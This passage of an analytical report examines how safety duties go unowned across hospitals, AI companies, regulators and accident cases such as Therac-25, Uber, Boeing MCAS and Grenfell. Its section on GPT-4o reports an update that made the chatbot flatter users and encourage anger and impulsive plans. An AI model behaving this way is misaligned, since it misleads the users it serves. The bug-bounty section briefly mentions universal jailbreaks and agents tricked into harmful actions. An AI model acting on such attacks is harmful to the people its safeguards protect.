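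Some respondents may not have known what others at their hospital knew. The association sought answers from whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, and a clinical quality team might check a model without telling that person. Still, IT departments usually control the data needed for such a check. Hospitals also named IT staff as accountable less often than any other group, at 41%, even though the head of IT usually answered the survey.

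Only 51% of hospitals responded, down from 58% the year before. The government's analysts weighted the answers to account for differences in size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they pay little attention to their software. The question about accountability was new in 2024, so no earlier figure shows whether sharing is becoming more common.

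Having several accountable bodies can work well. The analysts compare it to the "three lines of defence" that banks use for their financial models. The staff who use a model manage its everyday risks, a separate risk team oversees them, and internal auditors check whether both did their jobs. If the users skip a check, the risk team should notice. Landau defended this kind of overlap, which works because each group has a different task. A hospital where a committee, a department head and a senior executive all have the same vague duty to "evaluate AI" would give the same survey answer as one that divides the tasks, but each of the three could assume that another had done the work.

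To distinguish diffusion of responsibility from layered checking, a researcher could group the hospitals by the number of accountable bodies they named, then compare how many in each group monitored most of their models and how many answered "don't know." Hospitals with more bodies should monitor less and answer "don't know" more often if responsibility is diffused, and the reverse if the bodies add layers of checking.

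The published totals are consistent with the "don't know" answers coming entirely from hospitals that named one body or entirely from hospitals that named several. About 23% of hospitals named exactly one. If every "don't know" came from that group, 78% of it would have given that answer, while every hospital with several bodies would know what was happening. If every "don't know" came from hospitals with several bodies, about 24% of them would have given that answer, and sharing the duty would look like the problem.

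The comparison would need to use hospitals of similar size, because large hospitals have more committees and were also more likely to evaluate their models for accuracy and bias. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a bigger staff for the effect of more committees. The American Hospital Association sells the underlying data, so this wouldn't require a new survey.

### Two research literatures that rarely meet

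Research papers are a different kind of evidence and might show whether communities with overlapping concerns pay attention to each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety researchers mostly study how capable models might fail, get out of control or be compromised by an attack, whereas AI ethics researchers concentrate on discrimination and other harms from systems already in use.

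The study covered 3,555 papers available by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no comparable peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A paper counted as "disengaged" if it scored below 3 on both.

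By that measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without really discussing the other field's positions, 59 tried to bridge the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

The scoring is less certain than those percentages suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the language model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the final agreement figure isn't a fully independent check. They examined only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers in the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong elsewhere, but more than 93% of all papers would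 still be disengaged and the main result would hold.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the label just by not mentioning them. This makes the label hard to interpret, because someone who has found a faster way to detect unusual inputs may have no reason to discuss racial bias.

The topics that both fields study separately are more telling. When changing data causes a model to drift, safety researchers study the loss of performance, while ethics researchers study whether the model becomes less fair. A hospital rechecking its risk score would need to check both, because a score can keep its overall accuracy while getting worse for one group of patients. Work on defence against attack is also divided. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with ways to make models robust, including against adversarial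 attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

This fits the knowledge explanation, but professions that publish separately may still work together. Most people who install, secure or monitor AI systems never publish a paper, and those who do usually write for reviewers in their own field. A clinical engineer and a software engineer could check a model together every month even if their professional journals never cite each other.

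AI safety and AI ethics researchers also don't share a practical task the way security engineers and machine-learning engineers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted what papers discuss, not who works with whom, and deliberately left the social ties between the two communities to sociologists. Even joint papers wouldn't show that the work gets done, since a statistician and a doctor can publish an excellent plan for monitoring risk scores that no hospital gives anyone the time to carry out.

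## What published rules and product tests show about accessibility, flaw reports and a sepsis model

Interviews and surveys depend on what people know and are willing to admit. Anyone can read a law to see whom it names, or test a finished product, without asking its makers anything. This evidence can show that a duty was not met, but usually not why. A website that blind people can't use looks the same whether its makers had never heard of screen readers, thought another team would test it, had no money for testing or preferred not to know.

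### Whom the accessibility rules name

European law makes accessibility the duty of providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market under their own names. Article 16(l) of the EU AI Act requires them to make these systems comply with the accessibility requirements of two older laws. One covers the websites and apps of public bodies, and the other, the European Accessibility Act of 2019, covers certain products and consumer services.

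The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The law will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies that want to avoid the work a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design largely unchanged.

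It is also unclear how many high-risk systems point (l) covers. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Hogan Lovells says this duty has received far less attention than others, and reads it as applying only where accessibility law already covers the system. The European Accessibility Act covers consumer banking, online shopping, e-books, phone and internet services, and parts of passenger transport. A tool that helps a bank decide on consumer loans could fall under both laws. Software that a private employer uses to screen applicants is also high-risk, but the Accessibility Act doesn't list recruitment, so on this reading a blind applicant might gain nothing from point (l).

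The EU AI Act's recitals, which give the reasons for the law, suggest a broader reading by calling for "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so a court may eventually have to choose between this reading and the narrower one.

The EU AI Act also requires less checking of accessibility than of some other duties. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as showing that the system meets the requirements in one section of the law. That section covers matters such as accuracy and human oversight, but accessibility is in the next section. A provider could therefore pass the assessment without anyone having tried the system with a screen reader. Once the accessibility duty applies, a provider that neglects it could still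 be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 16.

The European Accessibility Act fills part of this gap. Manufacturers of covered products, such as cash machines and e-readers, must assess the products' accessibility before sale, give customers a single point of contact, and keep a register of products that fail the accessibility requirements and of complaints about them. But much AI software is provided as a service, and the Act exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff if their turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. A small AI company can therefore be exempt even if it has many users.

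Both laws place the duty on a company. The AI Act also requires providers to set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff, but it lets each provider decide who is responsible for accessibility, so the duty may still have no owner inside the company.

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) requires organisations that follow it to maintain "a traceable chain of human responsibility" for the accessibility of an AI system's decisions, and to publish the names and contact details of the people accountable for the system. They must have neutral experts verify that a system is accessible before buying it, pay disabled people to test it before use, and stop using it if it no longer meets the criteria.

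Besides covering the interface, the Canadian standard requires AI systems to be about as accurate and reliable for disabled people as for everyone else, so it would also apply to a chatbot that describes photographs wrongly to blind users. The committee that wrote it included accessibility consultants and specialists in AI ethics and data science, which may be why the standard covers both the interface and accuracy.

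The standard is voluntary, however, and Accessibility Standards Canada can't enforce it. It requires organisations to name accountable people but doesn't specify what budget or powers they need. An organisation could publish the name of somebody who can't delay a launch, as many of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed could not. The standard came out only in December 2025, so it is too early to expect much evidence of its effects.

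### What AI companies publish

The best-known company safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, deal with catastrophic risks, including help with making biological weapons. A company could follow such a policy exactly and still release a chatbot that no blind person could use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does warn that a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to disabled people. But the framework is voluntary, and it leaves each organisation to decide who should prevent this.

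Some companies publish separate accessibility reports. Amado-Salvatierra (2026), in *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*, lists the reports that makers of AI tools had published by July 2026. Anthropic had one on the iPhone app for its business customers, and Google had one on Gemini's interface. Neither company claimed in its report that the documents or slides its models produce would be accessible. Amado-Salvatierra found no public report for ChatGPT, though OpenAI may give one to customers who ask.

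Genially, Canva and HeyGen, which make design and video tools, went further and advertised features that help users produce accessible work. Genially describes accessibility as a responsibility it shares with the person who creates the content. That is reasonable, since only the teacher who adds a chart to a lesson knows what the chart is meant to explain. But a teacher who has never used a screen reader may not realise that the slides need checking, or that they share responsibility for it.

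### Tests of chatbots and AI-written websites

Most accessibility tests use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard. One of its criteria requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, and another requires everything to work from a keyboard.

Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025), in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, tested 106 working chatbots in fields such as healthcare, education and customer service. They used three automated tools and a fourth that guides a person through manual checks. More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility problem. The sample came from directories, articles and searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking", so it probably over-represents well-known products, whose makers can afford to test them.

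Two of the automated tools, Google Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights, gave the same chatbots average accessibility scores of about 87 out of 100. A manager who saw only that figure might think there was little to fix. Rajmohan and colleagues note that the two tools' accessibility scores agreed closely, but this is weak confirmation because PageSpeed Insights gets its scores by running Lighthouse.

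AI also writes websites now, often for people who never read the code. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents build 90 websites using four language models. The projects were a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The researchers then performed a visitor's tasks on each site, such as adding a recipe, and checked the pages along the way with three automated tools. Checking during the tasks can catch faults that appear only after a visitor has opened a menu or filled in a form.

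Eighty of the 90 websites passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. On average, about 80 elements on each site broke at least one criterion. The table lists the six most common faults that affected more than one project.

| WCAG criterion | Websites that failed | What it can mean for a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 90 of 90 | Pale text is hard to read with poor eyesight |
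| Name, role, value | 58 | A screen reader announces "button" without its purpose |
| Information and relationships | 37 | A screen reader can't tell which heading a table cell belongs to |
| Label in name | 36 | Someone using voice control says the words on a button and nothing happens |
| Keyboard | 22 | Someone who can't use a mouse can't scroll part of the page |
| Non-text content | 21 | A chart has no description |

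Huq and colleagues scored each website's accessibility, and the average was 88 out of 100. The score is 100 minus the average of two percentages: the share of the site's elements that break a criterion and the share of the criteria that the site breaks. It doesn't reflect how serious a fault is. Suppose a site has 500 elements, the tools cover 40 criteria, and the only fault is that a form's submit button doesn't work from a keyboard. The two percentages are 0.2% and 2.5%, so the site scores 98.65, though visitors who rely on a keyboard can't submit the form.

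Three blind testers also tried some of the websites. Even on sites from the highest-scoring quarter, each tester reported two to ten problems. The number of elements the tools flagged was a poor guide to how many problems the testers reported. On a travel site with 25 flagged elements, they reported two or three problems each, while on a meal planner with 15 they reported five to ten. Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, reviewed more than 30 studies and found that they often didn't involve disabled users directly and paid little attention to guidelines for people with cognitive disabilities.

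### Why the websites failed

Most of the web already fails such tests, so AI isn't necessarily to blame for these results. WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of the top million websites every year. In February 2026, 95.9% of them had detectable failures, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 a year earlier, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the 90 AI-written sites, because WebAIM used one tool and tested only home pages. Huq and colleagues note that in some earlier studies language models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did.

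Websites were inaccessible long before companies had AI governance staff, which weakens the claim that AI products are inaccessible because accessibility specialists and AI governance staff don't talk to each other. A fairer test would compare a company's chatbot with its ordinary web pages. If only the chatbot failed an accessibility test, the fault would more likely lie in how the company handles AI. If both failed, the company probably neglects accessibility in general.

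Huq and colleagues could read summaries of the coding agents' reasoning for 81 of the 90 websites. Accessibility came up in 39 of these, usually in connection with labels or page structure. Nearly half of the agents' recorded actions involved checking the finished site, but no agent ran a check specifically for accessibility on any of the 90 sites.

The simplest explanation for this is that the instructions rewarded a site whose features worked. Missing knowledge can't fully explain it, since the reasoning often included information about accessibility. Nor can diffusion of responsibility between departments, because one agent did the whole job. The result is only an analogy for human organisations, because an agent has no career or budget to protect. But it shows that putting two kinds of knowledge in one place doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the check.

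In a small trial, Amado-Salvatierra asked one general-purpose model for materials such as documents, slides and images, with and without a list of accessibility criteria in the prompt. With the list, the average compliance score rose from 24.2% to 96.7%. The size of the improvement is unreliable because the trial produced one item of each type under each condition, a single evaluator did the scoring, and the prompt listed much of what the evaluator was looking for. The result still suggests that some accessibility failures persist because nobody asks for accessible materials.

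Complete websites were harder to fix. Huq and colleagues repeated 24 of their builds with general written instructions telling the agent to audit accessibility. The average accessibility score rose from 88 to 92. Another set of instructions, which included scripts for testing contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4%. None of these sites became fully accessible either. With the general instructions, the score for working features also fell by an average of 19 points out of 100. If accessibility work breaks other features, the product manager has a reason to postpone it even when everybody agrees it matters.

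### A report that fits no form

Suppose a blind user finds that a chatbot often misreads the dose in photographs of medicine labels. The app works well with a screen reader, so an audit of its interface would find nothing wrong. Nobody has broken into a system, so the error isn't a software vulnerability in the usual sense. But it is more serious than most complaints because it could harm others who rely on the chatbot.

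Since 1999, a shared catalogue called CVE has given each known software vulnerability a number, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Red Hat, a software company, argued in a summary of its 2024 research that this system doesn't suit AI models well. It said that problems such as bias often fall outside the definition of a vulnerability, and that one wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model has a fault, because models make occasional mistakes anyway.

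The blind user would therefore need to find out how often the chatbot misreads labels. If the user tested 200 labels and the chatbot misread 12, the measured error rate would be 6%, and the true rate would probably be between about 3.5% and 10%. This estimate would be useful, but getting it would take 200 photographs and a sighted helper to check the answers. Few people who notice a mistake will do that much work before reporting it.

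Many companies pay outsiders to report security faults through bug-bounty programmes, but the main AI laboratories' programmes largely exclude reports about what their models say. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded such problems, saying that they are seldom separate bugs it can fix directly, and sent people to a feedback form instead. Google's programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for reports of attacks that make an AI tool leak private data or take actions the user didn't authorise. Google asks people to report harmful or wrong content through the product's feedback button.

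Anthropic has paid for reports of some faults in model behaviour since 2024, but its bounty is for "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get round a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty for some kinds of abuse and harm that aren't security vulnerabilities, such as tricking an AI agent into a harmful action. Neither programme covers a chatbot that misreads labels without anyone attacking it. At all three companies, the blind user would probably end up sending ordinary feedback.

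The companies have good reasons for narrow rules. A bounty works best when someone can confirm a fault, fix it and close the case. A misread label may have no single cause in the code, and if companies paid for every bad answer, they would receive more reports than they could read. A report excluded from a bounty still has an owner if somebody else has to deal with it. The published rules specify where the report should go, but not whether anyone must investigate it, tell the accessibility team or reply. The Canadian standard would require an organisation to acknowledge the report, give a timetable for handling it and offer a way to appeal.

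Companies other than the model's maker may also need to know about a flaw. If a pharmacy's app and a shopping assistant use the same model, both may misread the labels. The pharmacy can warn its customers but can't retrain the model, and the model's maker may not know that the pharmacy uses it to read labels. Red Hat proposed that a neutral committee give each confirmed hazard a number, as CVE does for vulnerabilities, and settle disputes about what counts as a hazard.

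Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made a more detailed, three-part proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with experts in security, law and machine learning. First, they recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. Second, AI companies would accept a much wider range of reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Third, a shared centre would pass each report to every company affected, since a method that gets round one company's safeguards often works on another's models too.

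Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a wider range of reports than its security programme. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard wording that its clients can use to promise legal protection for good-faith AI research. The shared centre is harder to set up because no single company can do it for the others, and each may hope that another will pay for it. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, with companies instead of departments as the players.

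Security specialists still think the sharing of reports needs work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked possible improvements to AI security and put better systems for sharing information and incidents second in importance. Some of the authors work for companies that could gain from the recommendations, although sharing incident reports would less obviously help their sales than the audits they also recommend. The ranking was about security, so a system built in response might not accept a report about a misread medicine label.

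### The Epic sepsis model

Outside researchers directly tested a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%.

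At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the score missed 67% of sepsis cases. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors often recognise sepsis without help, so the researchers counted the cases where an alert might have given them new information. The score flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

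The researchers also calculated how often the score would be higher for a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than for a randomly chosen patient without it. The result was 63%, compared with 50% by chance and the 76% to 83% that Epic had told customers to expect.

Part of that gap may come from what each side measured. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model at Michigan again. The same ranking measure was 87% when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The score may therefore have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that included later scores in its own check could have concluded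 that the model worked well.

Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. This may be a fair criticism. A different threshold could reduce false alarms but would miss more cases, and it couldn't improve the 63% figure, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The reply also shows that Epic, like the vendor of the imagined hospital's score, considered part of the work to be the customer's responsibility.

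The reply fits the diffusion explanation, but Epic also had a commercial reason to place the responsibility elsewhere once the results were public. The study can't show what other hospitals believed, or how many had checked the score privately and were satisfied. Michigan's researchers used records that the health system already held, and other large hospitals had similar records they could have used to check the score. Those that didn't check may have lacked an analyst, not thought of it, or not wanted to know.

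In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had redesigned the model. Epic changed the definition of when sepsis begins and the data the model uses, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. Local training should make the score fit each hospital better, and it makes the division of work clearer. It also gives more of the work to hospitals, including small ones that may have nobody who can do it.

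## What incident investigations found

People who test a finished product seldom learn why its makers did not carry out a duty. Accident investigators have a better chance, because they can often obtain emails and test records and question executives who would refuse a research interview. But they usually start work only after someone has been harmed, which limits what their findings can prove.

### A safety analysis that left out the software

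The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together the history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had earlier sold the Therac-20. The older machine had independent circuits to monitor the beam, as well as mechanical interlocks to stop it from running in a dangerous state. On the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to the software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protections. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from older machines.

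Somebody therefore had to establish that the machine was safe with a program controlling the beam, which took knowledge of both radiation equipment and how software fails. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It treated the computer as hardware that might fail because of a faulty part or electromagnetic noise. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

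AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of customers that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. He also seems not to have known that the software contained some of the Therac-20's code.

Hospitals relied on AECL's assurances about its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her, but the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it out, and the company's engineers said it couldn't. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no similar incidents. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, the following month, AECL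 repeated both claims and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. Nobody could find one, so the machine went back into service on 7 April and gave another patient an overdose four days later.

Leveson and Turner quote J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute, who explained in 1987 that hospital physicists traditionally advised manufacturers on safety but left them the major design decisions. Many physicists tested the interlocks on a new machine, but few had the time or resources to assess the whole design. This division of labour was sensible as long as the manufacturer did its part.

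Missing knowledge best explains AECL's part in the failure, since its analysts apparently didn't think software could have dangerous faults of its own. The hospitals' part looks more like diffusion of responsibility, though they had the excuse that the manufacturer kept reassuring them. Money may have mattered too. Leveson and Turner note that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware backups weren't worth the expense. It is hard to say how much this influenced AECL, because little is known about how the company managed its software and, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

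Engineers have cited the 1993 article widely. But in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson still found many hardware engineers too confident in software, and observed that where machines do have hardware backups, software often controls them. This suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main problem, since publicity should then have helped.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

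Uber had to keep the public safe while it tested an unfinished system on ordinary streets. This duty involved the engineers who designed the braking, the managers who supervised the operators, and specialists in safety management. Uber's self-driving division had no such safety specialists.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. After detecting an emergency, it waited one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, it didn't brake hard to make the crash less severe. The engineers relied on an attentive operator to step in.

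| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet aware of the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object but never classifies it as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and starts its one-second wait | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
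| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber's managers had reason to doubt that every operator was paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they used video from inside the cars to identify 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. But they rarely checked the videos unless somebody reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched the videos of this operator. In autumn 2017 Uber also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events during a drive, and smaller crews allowed the company to put more cars on the road.

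Uber also trained its operators to handle pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, but its software couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross there. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, and operators said they met them routinely. The NTSB doesn't establish whether the trainers ever spoke to the engineers. The engineers may have known about the limitation and expected the operators to compensate for it.

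The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Each part of the company relied on another layer of protection, which resembles diffusion of responsibility. Volvo's simulations suggested that its own braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a track. Missing technical knowledge is a weaker explanation than diffusion of responsibility, because by the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had changed the radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, and left Volvo's braking on. This suggests they could have solved the problem before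 the crash, or at least within months of being told to.

### What Boeing and its regulator assumed about pilots

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a program that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. The MAX had two of these sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

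Somebody had to make sure pilots could cope if MCAS activated by mistake. This work required flight-control engineers, test pilots, specialists in human factors (the study of how people use machines) and staff who certify aircraft for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

Based on FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once, so it rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". A more serious rating could have obliged Boeing to use more than one sensor. Boeing did test the situation on pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would without simulating the broken sensor. Unlike the crews of the two airliners, the pilots in the simulator therefore didn't have to deal with a shaking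 control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time.

The FAA accepted Boeing's assessment. Boeing was relying on the FAA's guidance, and the FAA was relying on Boeing's test of whether that guidance applied. International experts later looked for studies supporting the FAA's figures for pilots' reaction times and found none.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, strongly supports the knowledge explanation. Boeing never assessed MCAS as a complete function, and its description of the program was scattered over several documents. Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones, but the experts found no documented safety analysis of the extended version. The pilots who worked on certification and those who evaluated airline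 operations didn't necessarily know much about each other's fields. The experts called human factors a "cross-cutting" subject, but the FAA had very few specialists in it.

The FAA was also short of staff. Its office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

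People inside Boeing asked the right questions, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes their emails. In November 2012 an engineer described a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four employees authorised to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed or received these documents, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

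Another engineer asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. When the question came up again in June 2016, someone replied, wrongly, that the program would shut down if its data were faulty. Participants in a meeting the following week decided a redesign was unnecessary. Boeing told the committee that its experts had honestly judged that crews could manage the situation with familiar techniques.

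These engineers could raise a concern but couldn't insist on a change. Boeing's procedures also required the employees who acted for the FAA to try to settle problems inside the company before involving the regulator, and the international experts found signs of "undue pressure" on these employees. The authority explanation therefore fits this part of the case quite well.

The committee also found written evidence of a motive for keeping quiet. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 some employees warned that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's database contained the complaint that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". None of the interview studies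 of AI practitioners produced such direct evidence for the incentive explanation.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's account and strongly blamed both Boeing and the FAA. But they conceded that Boeing's description of MCAS was technically accurate, and that it was hard to know whether the company's silence was deception or poor judgement. In March 2016, for example, two senior managers approved the extension of MCAS to lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the extension, and the committee couldn't determine whether Boeing's pilot did.

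### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry under Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024.

Before the work began, someone needed to check that the new outer wall wouldn't spread a fire. The architect, Studio E, led the design. The main contractor, Rydon, took responsibility for both the design and the building work, and hired a cladding specialist, Harley. Exova, a firm of fire engineers, advised on fire safety. The inquiry concluded that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure they were safe. Harley, for instance, relied on the other firms and on the local council's building inspectors,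 who failed to check the design properly.

Exova wrote in an outline strategy that the refurbishment would have no adverse effect on the spread of fire up the outside of the building, and that a later version would confirm this. It never produced the later version, and nobody on the project insisted on it.

This accident fits the diffusion explanation better than any other here. But the firms seem to have firmly believed that the job belonged to another company, unlike players in the volunteer's dilemma. The firms should have learned otherwise from their contracts, but the inquiry found that Studio E, Rydon and Harley hadn't properly understood their obligations or had paid little attention to them.

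Clearer contracts might not have been enough. The inquiry found that the designers didn't know or didn't understand the relevant fire rules and guidance, so any one of them might have accepted the duty and still approved the panels. The manufacturer had concealed how dangerous the panels were, and they cost less than the zinc cladding originally planned.

### An over-agreeable chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

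OpenAI had to judge whether the model's manner was safe for the public. Expert testers, who talk to a new model before release, could notice a change in its manner, and some said that this one felt slightly off. Other staff ran the standard tests and compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users. But the test results looked good and the users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

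The testers' unease carried less weight because no measurement supported it. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had a similar difficulty when engineers asked them what score counted as a pass. Lack of authority is therefore a reasonable explanation, but lack of knowledge also contributed, because the testers described a change in tone and style without identifying it as sycophancy.

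OpenAI's account doesn't rule out the incentive explanation. A model that flatters people is likely to do well when a company asks whether users like it, and a company that wants more users has reason to trust the answer. The account can't show how much this mattered, because OpenAI investigated itself and chose what to publish. OpenAI did promise to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even without a measurement to support them.

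### Would investigators find the same gaps elsewhere?

In all these cases, people in one group relied on something that another group hadn't done, but that doesn't show that such gaps cause accidents. If 80% of large projects had an unowned safety duty that made no difference to the risk, investigators would still find such a duty in about 80% of the accidents they examined. To detect an effect, they would have to compare those projects with ones that had gone well, which incident investigations don't cover.

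Most of the organisations the Microsoft team interviewed weren't protecting their machine-learning models, which shows how serious this problem could be. If an attacker had damaged one of those models, an investigator would very probably have found an unowned duty at the organisation, but would have been just as likely to find one at an organisation that nobody had attacked.

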